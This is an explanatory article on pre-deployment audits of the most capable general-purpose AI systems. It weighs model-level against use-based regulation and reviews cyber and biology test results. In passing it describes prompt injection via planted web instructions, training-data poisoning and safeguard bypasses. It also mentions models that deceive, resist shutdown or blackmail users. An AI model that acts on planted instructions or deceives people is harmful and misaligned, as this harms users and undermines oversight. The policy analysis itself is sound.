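# Pre-deployment audits for the most capable general-purpose AI systems

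## General-purpose systems, narrow systems and audits

In a pre-deployment audit, an independent party examines an artificial intelligence (AI) system before a company releases it. Since 2023, some researchers have argued that the most capable general-purpose systems, the kind behind assistants such as ChatGPT, should undergo these audits and meet stricter rules than software that does one job, such as reading X-ray images. The argument depends on distinctions that people don't usually make in everyday speech. A model is different from a system, a capable system is not necessarily general, and an audit is different from a company's tests of its own products and from a government licence.

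### Models and systems

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents to find out how people use the terms "model" and "system". It defines a model as an architecture, which is the layout of the calculations, together with trained parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts until the calculations give useful results. A system is the model plus whatever else people need to use it, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by an international group of experts, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that joins several models of different sizes to a chat window, web access and other components. According to the European Commission, AI agents, which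 are programs that pursue a task over many steps, will also typically count as systems under EU law because they usually have an interface.

Legal duties can depend on this division. In the AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues recount, a Chinese court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model, because components of the application had drawn the material out. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used in training. It let the service resume once OpenAI had added disclosures, though the data may well have stayed in the model's parameters. An auditor faces a similar choice of what to examine. Tests of the finished system cover its safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring that prevent or limit harm from the model's capabilities. Tests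 of the bare model show what a user could get if those safeguards failed.

In this debate, "developer" means the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Many more companies build products on models that others trained.

### Narrow and general-purpose systems

Makers build and test a narrow system for one task or a small set of related tasks. One example is Vara MG, a German product for breast-cancer screening, which marks mammograms that look clearly normal and alerts radiologists when they pass an image it rates as highly suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on its use among more than 460,000 women at 12 German screening sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and they called slightly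 fewer women back for further checks (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3). The study was observational. Radiologists chose case by case whether to use the software, and the researchers adjusted for that choice statistically. But it was clear what the software was for and what would count as a mistake. The researchers could even count the misses that radiologists caught. In the group with AI support, 20 women whose images the software had tagged as normal turned out to have cancer.

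A general-purpose system has no fixed list of uses. The same chat assistant can explain a clause in a tenancy agreement, draft a letter to the landlord, then write and run a program to sort the tenant's receipts. Other companies can also build the underlying model into products its developer never thought of. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many different downstream systems and applications. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the definition in full.

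### Capability and generality

Capability is how well a system performs, and generality is how many different kinds of task it can perform at all. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) puts them on separate axes of a grid for tracking progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive work. Performance on the grid ranges from "emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person) to "superhuman" (better than everybody).

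*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reprints the grid with examples. Stockfish, a chess engine, is in the narrow column at the superhuman level because it plays chess better than any human and does nothing else. Llama 2, a chatbot model that Meta released in 2023, is in the general column at the emerging level. It can write a poem, suggest a recipe or answer a tax question, but a competent person would usually do better. A rule for "the most capable general-purpose systems" excludes Stockfish because it is not general and Llama 2 because far stronger general models exist.

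General models much stronger than Llama 2 can still be poor at chess. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan et al., 2026) had leading general-purpose models of February 2026 play one another, and used Stockfish to estimate who was winning throughout. Each model received the position and the moves so far as text, with no list of legal moves, and lost the game after four failed attempts at a single move. Google's Gemini 3 models, the strongest players, averaged fewer than 0.2 retries a game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five, and often more than ten. A frequent error was leaving the king in check, which no chess engine does. In an earlier test, *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o3 was the only general model to outplay the average chess.com user.

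A model's capability also varies too much between tasks to be captured by one number. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had the models play poker, Gemini 3 Pro lost chips overall, while Claude Opus 4.5, which had done badly at chess, came out ahead. Calling one general-purpose model "more capable" than another therefore means comparing their average performance over many tasks that someone has chosen.

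Generality comes in degrees too. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such schemes, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) faulted the grid for treating a system as either narrow or general, and proposed five levels based on the number and variety of tasks an agent has mastered. Levels may be better for classifying systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The grid lists AlphaFold as narrow, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to other problems, such as predicting how proteins interact.

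Frontier AI usually refers to general-purpose models and systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "near" as no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. A law needs a measurable threshold above which stricter duties apply. One candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

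### From training to release

A frontier model goes through several overlapping stages before public release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers begin by collecting and cleaning data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is not yet fit for most uses. In post-training, developers refine it with further examples or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied. Engineers then assemble the system by adding an interface, filters and scaffolding (software that lets the model plan and use tools).

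Company staff may use the model before anyone outside can, which is called internal deployment. Brundage and colleagues expect that developers might keep certain dangerous systems in-house. Testing for dangerous capabilities also happens in this period. Many developers follow a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Outside testers may take part, with black-box access (the model's inputs and outputs only) or white-box access (its internal workings as well). With either kind of access, the results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. A weak effort can miss an ability that a determined user would find.

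Release is often gradual. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a developer that widens access in steps as evaluations and small early deployments add evidence that the model is safe. The developer can host the model and let customers reach it through a website or a programming interface (API), or publish the weights for others to download and copy. The developer continues to update it after release, so the system people use months later may differ from the one testers saw. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

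The timing of a pre-deployment audit depends on what counts as deployment. Shevlane and colleagues define it as making the model available for use, such as in a product or through an API, and stress that this sharply increases the model's exposure to the outside world. Brundage and colleagues also count economically relevant use inside the company. If internal use counts, the audit has to take place before staff start relying on the model; otherwise, the auditor can wait for a nearly finished system with its safeguards in place. Pre-deployment testing ordinarily means testing before outside release. For example, the government institutes that test frontier models in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers then dealt with before release.

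### Evaluation, audit, certification and licence

People often use these four words loosely, and a company that "had its model tested" may mean any of several things.

| Check | Who examines | Against what | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Anyone with access, often the developer | Whatever measure the tester picks | Nothing automatic; the developer decides |
| Audit | An independent party | Stated criteria: the developer's claims, a standard or a law | A critical report, on which others may act |
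| Certification | A certifying body | A fixed standard | No certificate; sale may still be lawful |
| Licence | A public authority | Legal conditions for permission | No permission, so release is unlawful |

An evaluation measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Shevlane and colleagues make the same distinction among evaluations relevant to very large harms. Dangerous-capability evaluations test for abilities such as finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, while alignment evaluations test whether a model tends to use such abilities harmfully or to resist being shut down.

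Audits draw on evaluations, but an auditor can also read internal records, interview staff, and check facts such as how much compute a training run used. Opinions differ on what an audit should cover. Shevlane and colleagues have in mind an audit of the model, to inform a judgement about whether it is safe to deploy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its information security and its internal deployment of models, and they propose a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for how much confidence the findings deserve. An auditor normally cannot stop a release, but after a bad report the developer's board may postpone it, customers or insurers may withdraw, and a regulator may intervene if the law gives it grounds.

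Certification and licensing turn the result into a yes-or-no decision. The effect of a certificate depends on whether it is required. A developer that fails a voluntary scheme loses little more than a selling point. By contrast, Vara MG has CE certification, which medical devices need before they can be sold in the EU. In practice, a required certificate like this differs little from a licence. The four can also build on one another. For example, a licensing authority could demand an audit, and the auditor could rely partly on the developer's own evaluations.

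### Origins of the proposal

The proposal took shape in the spring and summer of 2023, soon after powerful chatbots had reached millions of people. In May, Shevlane and 20 co-authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes called for evaluations for extreme risks throughout training and deployment, and suggested that a risky training run could one day require approval from an outside auditor or a regulator. That same month, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) published a survey of experts from AI companies, academia and civil society in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. Of the 51 people who replied, out of 92 invited, 98% agreed that companies trying to build AGI should conduct pre-deployment risk assessments, dangerous-capability evaluations and third-party model audits. This figure should be read with some caution, because the researchers had chosen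 people already working on AGI safety and governance and had asked what companies should do, not what the law should require. Respondents were much less supportive of notifying a state actor before deployment, which had a mean score of 0.9 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.8 for the audits. In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered legal options in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and discussed voluntary certification, a supervisory authority with power to impose penalties, and licences for deploying frontier models and perhaps for developing them. They left narrow models, even dangerous ones, out of their definition of frontier AI because they thought more targeted rules could handle those models better. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that by autumn 2026 Anthropic and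 OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid open questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

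## Why general-purpose systems are argued to need rules of their own

The European Union first drafted its AI Act to regulate AI in particular uses. The draft made the provider of each system mainly responsible for it, according to *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE. ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still working on the Act, and they added a parallel set of rules for general-purpose models. The official reason, given in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, is that these models can do many kinds of tasks, so other companies build a range of AI systems on them.

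That reason concerns generality, and it would hold even for a model that could do no great harm. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Product safety rules attach to an intended use.
2. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so nobody can list all its hazards and test for them one use at a time.
3. A flaw in the model passes into every product that companies build on it.
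4. Only the developer can examine and repair the model itself.
5. Rules about products and uses will therefore miss some hazards, and general-purpose models need rules of their own that bind developers.

Different authors supply different parts of this argument, and every premise needs some qualification.

### Intended uses

Medicines are regulated product by product. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain that this suits drugs because their development is slow and changes little from year to year, and because a drug that has already shipped rarely becomes riskier through something its maker does later. Medical software is also regulated by product. In the EU and the United States, a program counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Vara MG, a breast-screening program, needs certification because its maker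 sells it for reading mammograms. A patient can upload a similar image to a chat assistant and ask what it shows, but device law may not apply if the developer never offered the assistant for diagnosis.

Some law takes no account of intended use. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, gives the example of hazardous cargo. People who transport explosives, petrol or infectious agents can be liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful, whatever the cargo is for. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that American regulators supervise many financial institutions as firms, with duties that vary by size. The premise that rules depend on intended use is therefore true of much product law but not all of it. The exceptions help the wider argument because they are precedents for rules that depend on what a thing is or who makes it.

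### Hazards that nobody can list

A lawmaker who wants to regulate AI by use has to predict the uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be very hard for general models, which may open up kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity that do not exist yet. An auditor who examines the model cannot foresee those uses either, but can test for abilities that many harmful uses have in common, such as finding exploitable flaws in software.

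How much this reveals depends on the hazard. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give examples where it reveals little. A phishing email tricks someone into opening a harmful link, but the email itself is ordinary. The malicious part is the linked web page, which the model writing the email has no access to. To make the model refuse, a developer would have to stop it from writing marketing emails too. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask questions about synthetic biology in general. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can misuse. They make exceptions for content that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children.

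Two prominent critics of model-level safety still see a purpose in testing models. Since somebody can always misuse a model, they would use red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) to learn what attackers have newly become able to do. The results would help defenders prepare instead of serving as a verdict on the model. The critics also want third parties to lead the testing, because a developer has a reason not to look. If it built a powerful attack with its own model and had no way to prevent such attacks, it would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a tool for attackers.

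### One flaw in many products

Ball and Ramakrishnan ask the reader to imagine a system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies use. Attackers might find prompts that bypass its safeguards. They might plant instructions on a web page that an AI agent will read, to trick it into revealing its user's private information. They might also slip material into the training data that makes the model malfunction when a particular event occurs later. Any of these attacks could make products fail across the economy at once, even if the model could not cause a catastrophe by itself.

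In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor agree that shared models carry this danger, and compare it to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many computers ran the same software. But they use the point to argue against licensing, because if only a few companies may build powerful models, more products will rely on each model and share its weaknesses. This objection is weaker against mandatory audits, at least if they cover only the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan count just five to ten American firms there, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so the cost of an audit would probably not reduce the number of firms much further.

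How much harm a model's flaw causes, however, depends on what each product lets the model do. Planted instructions are a serious danger to an agent that reads strangers' emails and can send money, but they matter much less to a tool that only summarises a company's own manuals. How far a flaw spreads also depends more on how widely the model is used than on how general it is. Generality makes wide reuse likely but does not guarantee it. If hundreds of firms licensed the same narrow face-recognition model, its errors would spread in the same way, while those of a general model with a dozen customers would spread very little. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, suggest that regulators could count a model's users as well as its training compute, to be sure of catching the most widely used models.

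### What only the developer can examine

Some dangerous traits, such as a tendency to deceive, may arise during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the people and companies who use a model will generally be unable to detect such traits or deal with them competently. They add that it makes little sense to put the duty on users if the danger is that the model will defraud or blackmail them. According to Recital 101 of the AI Act, a model's provider has to document the model and keep the documents up to date, because companies that build on it need to understand it to fit it into their products and meet their own legal duties.

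The premise fits closed models best. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough skill can study the model's internal workings and retrain their own copy. But outsiders still have no access to the training records, the internal test results or the staff who made the decisions. Brundage and colleagues warn that even when a developer publishes its results, outsiders rarely learn the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Open release also makes flaws harder to fix, because the developer cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded.

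Some of what needs examining also lies outside the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that guards a powerful training method so badly that a foreign adversary steals it. They also describe a capable agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology but works alongside a weaker model that does. Tests of a single model would miss both problems. Brundage and colleagues likewise trace risk to the way digital systems, hardware and company governance interact. The premise is therefore a good reason for rules that bind developers, but it does not settle whether those rules should be about models or about companies as a whole.

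### The case for regulating uses

The main alternative is to regulate what people do with AI and place few requirements on the models themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this, with exceptions such as transparency requirements. A hospital that installs an AI tool knows which patients it will affect, who checks its output and what happens when it is wrong, while the company that trained the underlying model usually knows none of this. The hospital also already has to follow medical law. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most high-risk sectors are heavily regulated whether or not anyone uses AI, and that people who call AI unregulated tend to be thinking only of rules about models.

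Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the self-driving car. American federal, state and local authorities set standards, gathered evidence and could take away a company's licence. Waymo, which had a strong reputation for safety, became the market leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these outcomes. That is plausible, although they compare only four companies (the fourth is Tesla). The case also fits their preference because a self-driving car does one job, in public, under an authority that already existed.

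Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media fits their account less well. The algorithms that choose what people see are a kind of AI, and many people blame them for serious social harm, yet regulators were slow to act and market pressure did not correct the problem. After a crash, investigators can usually tell whether the car failed, but attributing a social harm to a news feed is much harder, and researchers still disagree about it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A general-purpose assistant could easily have both kinds of use, so sector law would probably cover some of its harms well and others badly.

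Rules about uses can also be more burdensome than rules about models, because many more people have to follow them. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that a firm might have needed an assessment before advertising a vacancy on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the post, or even before asking a chatbot to help write the job description. A narrower bill could avoid these results, but the example makes it hard to assume that regulating uses is less burdensome.

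Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, made in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also for the Knight Institute, is that limits on release burden the companies that make tools and the public that benefits from them, while the wrongdoers are a small minority. They recall that the United States once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The restrictions were later rolled back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also fear that limits on AI would escalate from evaluations to licences and then to bans on open-weight models.

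### Harms with no regulated deployer

The usual reply is that use-based rules need somebody to obey them. A hospital is likely to comply because it could lose its licence, but a criminal gang that uses a model to break into computers will not. The same problem arises if a model harms its own user, since the user is then the victim. A model can also cause harm before anyone outside the company deploys it, and Brundage and colleagues note that it need never become part of a public product to do so. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets. They concede that market regulators could deal with some of the risks in that case, but a company that uses a model for its own research might have no sector regulator.

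Narayanan and Kapoor accept that wrongdoers will ignore the rules, so they would put defenses where attacks happen. Email filters and browser warnings stop phishing, whoever wrote the message. A would-be bioterrorist still has to obtain materials and equipment, so sellers can screen orders. This approach puts duties on other parties, such as companies that make synthetic DNA, and it also works against dangers unrelated to AI. It seems most promising where an attack depends on a physical step that few companies control, and software attacks have no such step. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are poorly defended and at real risk, and that governments have invested too little in protecting them. Until that changes, these defenses will be incomplete, and the people who have to prepare for a new model will benefit from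 knowing early what it can do.

How much time there will be to build defences is disputed. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from a group that forecasts AI progress, predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will start improving itself in a loop and soon surpass any estimate of its limits. If that is right, defences that take years to build may arrive too late. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner broadly accepts that advancing AI could enable catastrophic misuse, but argues that a strict effort to keep powerful models out of most people's hands would be ineffective and would damage freedom. Toner prefers to make society more resilient.

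Legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. This seems right, and it suggests sorting hazards by who is best placed to deal with them. A hospital can check whether a tool suits its patients, but only a developer, or someone the developer gives access, can check whether a closed model learned to deceive during training.

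Rules about models can also have gaps. EU law requires the providers of some general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the definition of a serious incident refers to a list of events that the act gives for AI *systems*. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models, and two cases from May and June 2026. It finds important limitations in the reporting duty and urges regulators to interpret it in light of the model rules' purpose, so that similar incidents are reported.

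### Strict rules for general systems, light ones for tools

Anthony Aguirre, who is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, wants much stricter limits. Aguirre would stop companies from building AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, unless they can show that it is safe and controllable, and would encourage "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three properties or has it in a form that people can manage. Strong autonomy means carrying out complex tasks of many steps without much human oversight. Strong generality means a wide range of uses, including tasks for which nobody deliberately trained the model, and a marked ability to learn new ones. Strong intelligence means matching human experts on the tasks the system does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks. The number of strong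 properties determines the rules:

| Tier | Strong properties | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| 2 | Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limits on the risk of major harm, plus features such as a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
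| 4 | Any system above a set amount of computing power | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Legal liability would follow a similar pattern. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. A developer could avoid this by showing that its system is weak, passive or narrow. Narrow here means that the system has a fixed and quite limited set of tasks, which the developer specifically designed and trained it to do.

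Under Aguirre's scheme, generality alone does not subject a system to independent audits. Aguirre lists GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, as strong in generality but not in intelligence or autonomy, which puts it in tier 1. AlphaFold, the protein program, is also in tier 1 because it is strong in intelligence but not generality. Independent audits begin in tier 2, which covers systems strong in two of these properties. Aguirre argues for strictness because of the combination of properties and the severity of the harm it could cause. The tiers may also be hard to keep separate because, as Aguirre admits, pushing one property very far tends to increase the others. For example, a very capable general model may be easy to turn into an autonomous agent.

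### Three cases that strain the distinction

A biological design tool is a program that learns from data such as DNA or protein sequences and proposes new ones with properties a researcher wants, such as a protein that binds to a virus. Even a narrow tool may be dangerous, since someone could use it to look for properties that make a pathogen worse. European rules for general-purpose models probably miss many such tools. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the main sign that a model is general-purpose is that it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that produces only protein sequences does not meet the second condition. But the test is only indicative. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes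 that a model that meets the test may not count as general-purpose if it lacks "significant generality", and one that fails the test may count if it has it. The guidelines leave that term undefined. The commentary gives a weather-forecasting model as an example of one that probably falls outside the rules. A biological model that researchers can adapt to many problems would be harder to classify.

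Aguirre makes an exception for this case, writing in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. The American executive order of 2023, since rescinded, took a partly similar approach to biological capabilities. Heim and Koessler also accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and they leave these partly to rules outside the regime for general-purpose AI. Kapoor and Narayanan would concentrate on later steps such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening that compares orders with known dangerous sequences could miss a new one proposed by a design tool, but their measures also include using AI to assess how risky new compounds are. None of them argues that a biological tool is safe because it is narrow, though narrowness may make it easier to examine, because experts can draw up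 a much shorter list of what could go wrong.

Medical imaging software is narrow, yet it needs certification before sale, and this strictness is justified because a missed cancer can kill. Any case for stricter rules on general systems therefore cannot rest on the idea that narrow systems as a class deserve lenient treatment. Narrowness does make the check more informative, since examiners of a tool like Vara MG know what counts as a miss. Examiners of a general assistant would first have to decide which of its many tasks to test and what would count as failure in each.

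The third case is a general model that a company adapts to one task. Suppose a software firm takes a general-purpose model, trains it further on radiology reports and sells it to hospitals as an assistant for drafting them. The product has an intended use, and the hospital knows the context, so use-based rules can apply. But the product is still built on a general model, which may keep many of its other abilities and any flaws from its original training. The EU divides the duties between the model's original developer and the company that builds it into a system. PPC Land reports that the original developer normally remains responsible for the model even after another company does this, unless that developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. A developer that builds its own model into a product has both sets of duties.

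This division is sensible, but both parties may be unsure exactly what the adaptation changed. Heim and Koessler report that further training and similar improvements can raise a model's capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Companies often adapt the same model many times, long after its developer has finished testing, and an audit of the original cannot cover all the results. The adapted assistant also would not clearly count as narrow under Aguirre's definition, since much of its training had nothing to do with radiology. Such products may become common even for tasks that look simple. Aguirre observes that driving is nominally a narrow task, yet doing it reliably requires a great deal of knowledge about the world.

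### What generality alone justifies

Together, the premises make a good case for examining the model itself, separately from the products built on it. Product tests will not cover uses nobody has thought of yet, and it would be wasteful, and often impossible, for every customer to search for the same flaw. The examination needs the developer's cooperation, and its findings should reach downstream companies. Product rules will still be needed for much that lies outside the model, such as phishing filters, hospital procedures and the checks around a loan decision.

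The case for stricter rules also depends on how much harm the model could do. EU law reflects this. According to the European Commission, providers of general-purpose models have a basic set of duties, from which some open-source models are exempt. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission and ensure the model's safety and security. A small general-purpose model that writes poems and answers tax questions may need documentation, and perhaps a few tests for its business customers, but its generality is no reason to treat it more strictly than a medical device or a virology program.

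Narayanan and Kapoor's objections are strongest against licences and limits on who may have a model, and much weaker against an audit that ends in a report. In their 2026 essay, they place voluntary evaluations before deployment fairly low on their scale of extraordinary measures, because the results could give defenders time to prepare. They also say that people on both sides of the debate support auditing. A compulsory audit would be a bigger step, and one that could block a release would be bigger still. Supporters of either would have to show that the possible harm is severe enough to justify it.

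## Why the most capable systems are argued to need the strictest rules

Supporters of compulsory audits think the possible harm is severe enough because of what the most capable models can do. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The more capable a system is, the greater the worst harm it can do or help someone to do.
2. Developers cannot reliably predict dangerous capabilities before they train a model.
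3. A developer does not bear the full cost of a disaster, so it will spend too little on preventing one.
4. Nobody can undo some releases, above all the publication of a model's weights.
5. Capable agents can work around restrictions, so safeguards that held for weaker models may fail.
6. The most capable systems therefore need the strictest rules, including an independent examination before release.

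In 2023, the researchers who called for such audits had to rely largely on forecasts, but by late 2026 measurements were available. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, risks that were once hypothetical are now documented concerns. For example, models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. The measurements support some of the premises much better than others.

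### Breaking into networks

The clearest evidence comes from hacking tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses for an attacker to find. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a range called The Last Ones, where an attack on about 20 machines takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range.

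AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, so a model has to find a route that the designers did not intend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

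The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A bank with security staff on duty would be a harder target. But plenty of organisations have no security staff, and an attacker who stole the model or got past its safeguards would have it in roughly the state AISI tested. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

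There is also evidence from real software. Experts testing GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI saw it find previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and build working attacks that exploited them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

### Help with biological weapons

The evidence from biology is more mixed. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, examined GPT-6.2 Astra in the weeks before its release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks difficult questions drawn from research and laboratory work. With OpenAI's biology filters off, the model correctly answered about 61% of the questions it did not refuse, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

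SecureBio also had the model try to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers about them. A version without biology safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, sometimes beating the published results. If a capable general model can rebuild one of the narrow biological tools discussed earlier from a paper, withholding the tool while publishing the method gives less protection than it used to.

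However, a model can be more capable overall without being more dangerous in every field. SecureBio found no step change from GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier. The virology score rose by around three percentage points, but scores fell for molecular biology, highly specialised knowledge, and getting dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening software (the last from 72.8% to 69.8%).

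Answering questions is also a long way from making a weapon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which people used Claude Mythos 5.2 to work on research problems. One problem was about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of its 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the weaker Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of minor variations.

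Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns producing known weapons, and CB-2 concerns producing new ones. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is also below CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have put it above that threshold.

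### The marginal-risk objection

Critics answer that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could do anyway, rather than the worst harm a model could help with. Good hacking tools and biology textbooks are already available. A developer might argue that publishing its model would change little because people can already download a rival that scores about as well.

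This objection is fair, and it sometimes favours the developer. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra added little in biology. But GPT-6 Astra added a great deal in hacking, since GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Finding this out requires testing both models, so the objection is about how to interpret an audit's results.

It also leaves open what to compare a new model with. Suppose ten releases in a row each make an attack 10% easier than the one before. Every developer can truthfully say that its model added only a little, but together the ten have made the attack about 2.6 times easier. Mowshowitz similarly worries that Anthropic's biology results, which rise modestly with each model, might not show in advance when one has become truly dangerous. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without AI, would avoid the problem, but it would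 make recent models look more alarming than their own contribution warrants.

### Capabilities that developers do not foresee

If developers could predict a model's abilities, they could prepare for them, and regulators could rely more on estimates. Hacking ability is hard to predict partly because it can arise without developers aiming for it. Anthropic believes that any cyber skill its Sonnet 5 model shows probably comes from its general capabilities, since the company did not optimise it for cyber work. A developer trying to build a better programming assistant may therefore also make the model better at hacking.

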